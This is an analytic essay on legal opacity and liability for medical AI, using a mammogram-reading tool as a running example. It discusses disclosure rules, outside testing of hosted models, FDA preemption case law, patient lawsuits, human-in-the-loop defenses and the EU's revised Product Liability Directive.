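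They would also need mammograms from healthy women to measure false alarms, since software that flagged every image would have a sensitivity of 100%. Even then, they would not know how radiologists act on the scores. A woman in Group B whose tumor the software missed would learn that it misses one in five such cancers, but she would not learn why it missed hers.

A Medicare trial program shows how much a comparison of outputs can reveal. In the program, AI vendors help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that human review raised the figure to 84%. The reviewers had overturned more than half of the AI's refusals. This comparison didn't require an explanation of the algorithm, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group,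 had to sue for the records.

Outside testers would have more trouble finding images. Screening detects roughly five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, so an ordinary collection would need about 40,000 mammograms from each group to include 200 cancers. Someone would also have to follow the women for a year or more to find cancers that every reader had missed. Hospitals have such records, but the privacy rules and contracts that Tschider counts as legal opacity restrict their use. A smaller test may be inconclusive. If the software found 23 of 25 cancers in Group A and 20 of 25 in Group B, the percentages would be the same as before, but the interval would run from about −7 to 31 points.

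Tschider's scheme gives testers a model but no patient data to test it on. A public body could assemble a set of labeled images and keep it secret from vendors. It would have to run the model on its own computers, because a vendor that received the images could train on them before the next test.

A rival could also copy the algorithm by training its own network on the hosted version's scores, as researchers did with the online service that Price and Rai describe. Tschider considers the risk of reverse engineering low because the algorithms are too inscrutable to work out, but this kind of copying doesn't require understanding them. Constant retraining would make such a copy go out of date, but most medical devices are locked rather than constantly retrained.

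The exclusive rights might not stop the copier either. They would cover the vendor's process for creating the algorithm, or the system around it, and a rival that learned from the answers would have used a different process. The patent office could reduce the risk of copying by registering testers, limiting the number of images each may submit, or returning "suspicious" or "not suspicious" instead of an exact score. Each limit would also make honest testing harder. The sensitivity test above would need only the simpler answer, but a tester checking whether scores shift slightly with the type of scanner would need the exact score.

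Finally, the version on the website might differ from the one in the hospital. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it, and a vendor could host a better model than it sells. More often the difference would be innocent, since a hospital may choose its own cutoff for a suspicious score, or its scanner may process images in a way the test page does not reproduce. Tschider would make vendors update the page when they adapt a system to a new use, which would cover some of these cases. A regulator could also require a digital fingerprint of the model file so that a hospital could check that it has the version the testers examined, although the hospital would still have to test the software on its own patients.

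### The federal rule on predictive tools

The United States has had a narrower version of the written disclosure that Tschider wanted. In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on the software that hospitals and doctors use for patient records. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, the rule was meant to give clinical users a "consistent, baseline set of information" about the algorithms that help them make decisions. More than 96% of hospitals use software certified under the department's certification program.

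Since January 2025, a rule has required developers whose certified software includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis warning, to provide 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include who built and paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. The rule does not require developers to explain a particular score or provide a version for outsiders to test. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains that the rule applies to tools supplied as part of certified software. A mammogram reader that a hospital licenses separately would therefore probably fall outside it.

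The government is now withdrawing the requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the program, first proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 2026 drops only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still abolishes the 31 disclosures. They remain mandatory until the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, a date given in GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

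ONC proposed the removal mainly because clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients. It also thought that the cost of compliance discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and check software.

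That reply is good, and it also applies to Tschider's scheme. A doctor may have no use for a list of training hospitals during a shift, but a purchasing committee can compare the list with the hospital's own patients before signing a contract. From December 28 the committee will have to negotiate for that information, and a community hospital has less bargaining power than a large chain. Nonalgorithmic adds that the FDA does not review many of the tools built into record software, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal safeguard for those tools.

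## 2021 to 2026: opacity and liability for medical AI

Disclosure and testing may prevent some missed cancers, but they do not compensate patients whose cancers the software has already missed. In *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence*, Tschider (2021) argues that injured patients need to be able to sue because FDA review cannot catch every fault in an AI device, and that federal law stops some of them from doing so.

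### Suits that federal law blocks

Most injury suits in the United States rest on state law, which federal law sometimes displaces, or "preempts." When Congress gave the FDA broad powers over medical devices in 1976, it barred the states from imposing any requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that had reached the market through 510(k) review, which is less demanding than premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked a suit over a balloon catheter that had gone through premarket approval. The FDA had found the catheter reasonably safe, and a jury verdict that its design was negligent would have added a state requirement.

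A patient can still sue over a device with premarket approval if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. But *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) bars claims that a company deceived the FDA, and Tschider shows it is often unclear which FDA documents count as requirements. The agency publishes much of its advice on software as nonbinding guidance.

The vendor of the mammogram reader could therefore be sued if its product was cleared through 510(k), but would be mostly immune if it had premarket approval. Tschider cites an estimate that 95% of devices on the market remain open to lawsuits, although the protected ones can do the most harm. QuantX, an AI tool for reading breast images, is in the FDA's middle class, probably because a radiologist has to confirm its findings. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the De Novo route blocks lawsuits.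 Tschider wants only a full review to block them (the article once says the opposite, evidently by mistake).

Liability is harder to determine when AI is built into a larger machine. The FDA may give a surgical robot premarket approval but review its guidance software through the lighter 510(k) process. Tschider fears that courts will then treat the software as though the FDA had examined it fully. In *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), which Tschider discusses, a federal appeals court considered the parts of a hip implant separately and blocked the claims about the part that had premarket approval. The same method would partly ease Tschider's concern by leaving lightly reviewed software open to suit.

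Tschider wants lawsuits as well as FDA review for two main reasons. Suits compensate people, which review does not, and they bring out information the agency never had. The FDA's expert panel for heart devices, for example, consisted of four cardiologists and one specialist in regulation, with no software expert. Tschider adds that AI keeps changing after approval, and describes QuantX as learning from new images. Most reviewed devices are locked, but even a locked model will be used with patients and scanners unlike those in its trial.

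The usual objection is that makers would have to pay for both the review and the verdicts, and so would develop fewer devices. Tschider accepts that device suits are expensive and calls the likely cost of AI suits "anyone's guess". Sharkey, another specialist in injury law, is more confident in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) that regulation and lawsuits work well together. Sharkey takes FDA-approved medical products, which face both, as a model for AI in general, because each system can inform the other.

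### The patient's lawsuit

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) concludes that AI developers run almost no risk even when a suit can go ahead. If the FDA had cleared the mammogram reader through 510(k) and the patient sued its vendor, her case would probably look familiar to a judge. Medical Economics' *Defining AI liability* (2025) reports that David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, expects early AI cases to resemble traditional device suits, with patients accusing manufacturers of negligence or of selling a defective product.

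The court would first have to decide whether the software is a product. Courts usually apply products liability, the law on defective goods, to physical things, and they usually apply ordinary negligence to software supplied on its own. The FDA calls the mammogram reader a device, but a state court might still call it a service. The law is unsettled, and at least one federal court has let products liability claims over social media sites proceed.

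To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the vendor owed her reasonable care, failed to provide it, and thereby caused her injury. According to Tschider, courts have not yet established what reasonable care means for an AI developer. To prove the failure, the patient would want the vendor's training and testing records, which the vendor keeps as trade secrets. Tschider also expects foreseeability to be a problem, since a developer is liable only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, and an inscrutable system may fail in ways nobody expected. Tschider would therefore assign responsibility to whoever had the most information, usually the developer. In this case, though, the vendor could hardly claim that a missed cancer was unforeseeable, because any test of a mammogram reader measures how often it misses cancers.

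Tschider argues that inscrutability also makes causation hard to prove. In this case, much of the proof does not depend on the network. The original image shows the tumor, and the hospital's records show the low score. The radiologist can testify about whether a high score would have changed the decision, and an oncologist can estimate how a year's delay affected the patient's chances. But technical opacity does make it hard to show that a careless choice by the vendor, such as using too few images of dense breasts, produced the low score.

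For a design defect, the patient generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk without unacceptable drawbacks. Tschider considers this one of the hardest things to prove, because companies keep their designs confidential and reverse engineering software reveals little. But some alternatives are simple, such as lowering the score at which the software flags a patient. Suppose that of 10,000 women screened, 50 have cancer, and that at the vendor's cutoff the software flags 42 of them along with 900 healthy women. At a lower cutoff, it would flag 46 of the women with cancer and 1,500 healthy women, which is 150 more false alarms for each additional cancer found. A jury could decide, without knowing how the network works, whether the vendor should have accepted those extra false alarms. The patient's expert would need only the women's scores, including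 the patient's own, which would have to lie between the two cutoffs.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, like a car that leaves the factory without a bolt. Such a defect is easier to prove because the maker is liable however careful it was. Every copy of a locked network is the same, so this claim would help only if the hospital had received a corrupted or outdated file. Tschider points out that AI developers design and build a system in one continuous process, so courts may disagree about which rule applies.

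Tschider also places some hope in a rule that lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, if such accidents ordinarily happen only when a product is defective. This would work for a surgical robot that stopped mid-operation, but it is of little use against a cancer detector, because even a good one misses some cancers.

Finally, the patient may claim that the vendor failed to warn of a risk. In most states the vendor owes that warning to the doctor, who is supposed to advise the patient. Tschider doubts that any label could convey the risks of a system that its own developers cannot explain. But a vendor can warn of a weakness it has measured. If its tests showed that the software missed one in five cancers in patients like her, and it did not tell the hospital, she would have a strong claim, with a test report as her main evidence. The vendor could not easily argue that she had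 accepted the risk, because that defense requires her to have known of the danger and understood it. She may not even have known that software had read her mammogram.

### What a court can make the vendor disclose

Much of this evidence is secret, but a patient who sues can obtain it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A judge can protect trade secrets with a protective order, which may allow only the patient's lawyers and experts to see the files. A confidentiality clause in the vendor's contracts does not override a court order, and HIPAA has an exception for court proceedings that could cover the training images. All three of Tschider's sources of legal opacity are therefore much weaker barriers in discovery.

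Tschider similarly proposes that courts decide what a company must produce, regardless of its claims to secrecy, with suitable protection for what it discloses. They would consider the details of the system, how far the company shaped its design and how much control it has over the live version.

A judge can dismiss a patient's suit before discovery if the complaint contains too few facts to make the claim plausible, and the patient may need the vendor's files to find those facts. Legal opacity probably harms patients' cases most at this stage. Tschider therefore wants judges to accept, at first, an account of how the AI probably caused the injury, based on what the patient could observe. Published test results would also help, but they are often missing, as the gaps in the FDA's public summaries show.

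Discovery cannot make the network intelligible, because the patient's expert would learn no more from the weights than the vendor's engineers can. But if the vendor had archived the version that scored her image, the expert could test it on that image and on images from hundreds of similar patients.

A protective order also keeps the findings from people outside the case. The next patient's lawyer may have to start again, and a vendor that settles may insist on confidentiality. This weakens Tschider's argument that lawsuits spread information about unsafe devices.

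### The radiologist as a shield

The vendor can also argue in its defense that a radiologist looked at the image and agreed with the software. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price define a "human in the loop" as a person who takes part in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. Tschider adopts the definition and gives three reasons for having such a person: the system may need one to work, someone may have to catch its errors, or the company may want someone else to take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with machines, calls a person who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

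A contract can strengthen this protection. The vendor's license might require a radiologist to read every image in full before seeing the score, and make the hospital cover any claim that results if the radiologist doesn't. A radiologist with a hundred images to read might skip the full reading.

Tschider wants courts to refuse to enforce such terms against individuals, because people cannot properly supervise a system they do not understand and developers often do not design with those people in mind. Shifting the loss also gives the developer less reason to improve the product. But Tschider would be less strict when the loss falls on a "sophisticated organization". A hospital may well be one, so this clause might still be enforceable.

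The patient never signed the license, so it does not prevent her from suing the vendor, although it may determine who finally pays. Tschider's main example, Tesla's Autopilot, is closer to a consumer contract. Tesla had defeated most suits over Autopilot by pointing to instructions in its manuals that drivers stay in control at all times. That defense has since become less reliable. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash that killed a bystander, although the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

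A radiologist is better placed than a driver to correct the machine because the radiologist has years of training, has more than a split second to decide, and can read the image without the software. Tschider accepts that experts are better placed to challenge AI. They still make mistakes when using it, as Jabbour's experiment with biased predictions showed. The radiologist's presence also helps keep the software out of the FDA's highest class, which leaves the vendor without the protection of *Riegel*.

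Crootof, Kaminski and Price want the law to specify the human's role and ensure that the person can perform it. They call people who are included only for show "warm bodies". Tschider focuses more on the product, which she argues should be safe even without human oversight. That is a demanding standard for software designed as a second reader, since the vendor may have relied on the radiologist to find cancers the software misses. Tschider would let a developer take the human into account only if it could show that it had designed the system for that person's use.

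### A statute for AI developers

That rule is part of a federal statute Tschider proposes. A new agency, the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Administration, would write rules, investigate complaints, audit companies and impose fines. It would not approve products before sale, because Tschider thinks requiring approval would slow innovation and burden start-ups. The FDA would remain in charge of medical devices and could consult the new agency's experts.

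Developers would have to design, train and test a system for its expected uses, including tests for bias and security. They would have to name an executive responsible for safety and submit their plans to an internal review board. They would keep design documents, including rejected designs, for at least ten years, and could not use legal privilege to withhold their decisions about known risks from a plaintiff. They would register every system and host the complex ones for public testing. In 2021 Tschider had proposed exclusive rights in return for hosting, but this version makes hosting compulsory, with exclusive rights as an option.

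The hospital would have duties too. It would have to assess the software before using it and would be responsible for the risks it knowingly accepted. If it made no assessment, it would be responsible for all the risks. This could be harsh on a community hospital with little bargaining power and no experts to examine a neural network.

Tschider treats a private right to sue as an open question but makes a case for it. Under her proposal, all AI would count as a product, and any defect that appeared in a registered use would count as foreseeable. A patient who proved that the vendor had broken a statutory duty, for example by skipping a risk assessment, would not have to propose an alternative design. Contract terms limiting liability would not protect the vendor. Vendors of systems that keep learning would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, while a mammogram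 reader that is locked, so that it no longer learns, would fall under the rules on design defects.

Under these rules nobody would have to explain the network, but the patient would still have to show that the breach of duty caused her cancer to be missed. Statistics might be enough to show this. In the earlier example, the software found 160 of 200 cancers in Group B and 184 of 200 in Group A. Suppose the patient belongs to Group B, the vendor skipped the required bias test, and an expert shows that better training data would have raised the Group B figure to 184 without losing any of the original 160. The software would then have found 24 of the 40 cancers it missed, or 60%.

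A civil plaintiff generally has to show that her account is more likely true than not, so she could win if nothing distinguished her tumor from the other 39. If better data would have raised the figure only to 176, the share would be 16 of 40, or 40%, and she would probably lose. Some judges are reluctant to decide on such figures alone, but the expert could also run her image through the retrained network.

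Tschider calls the proposal a starting point to develop in a later article and concedes that Congress may not pass it. If it doesn't, courts could still treat all AI as a product and be more flexible about proof of an alternative design.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has already adopted several of these ideas. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether or not it comes inside a physical device, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume the product was defective.

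The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that they are likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show this difficulty. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. It cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract, and a mistake by someone else, such as the radiologist, does not reduce what it owes her.

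These rules remove much of the need for an explanation, but one missed cancer would not prove a defect. The directive defines a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect, and they are not entitled to expect mammogram-reading software to find every tumor. The patient would still need test results showing that the software performed worse than it should have.

Crowell & Moring's *Unhappy Consumers Will Drive the Next Wave of AI Lawsuits* says the EU's new Product Liability Directive took effect in December 2024. However, its rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products, although a software update that substantially changes one can bring it under the new rules. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there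 could not normally rely on the new directive against a private vendor, because directives bind states, not companies. The European Commission has also withdrawn a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, so a negligence claim against the hospital or the radiologist still depends on national law.
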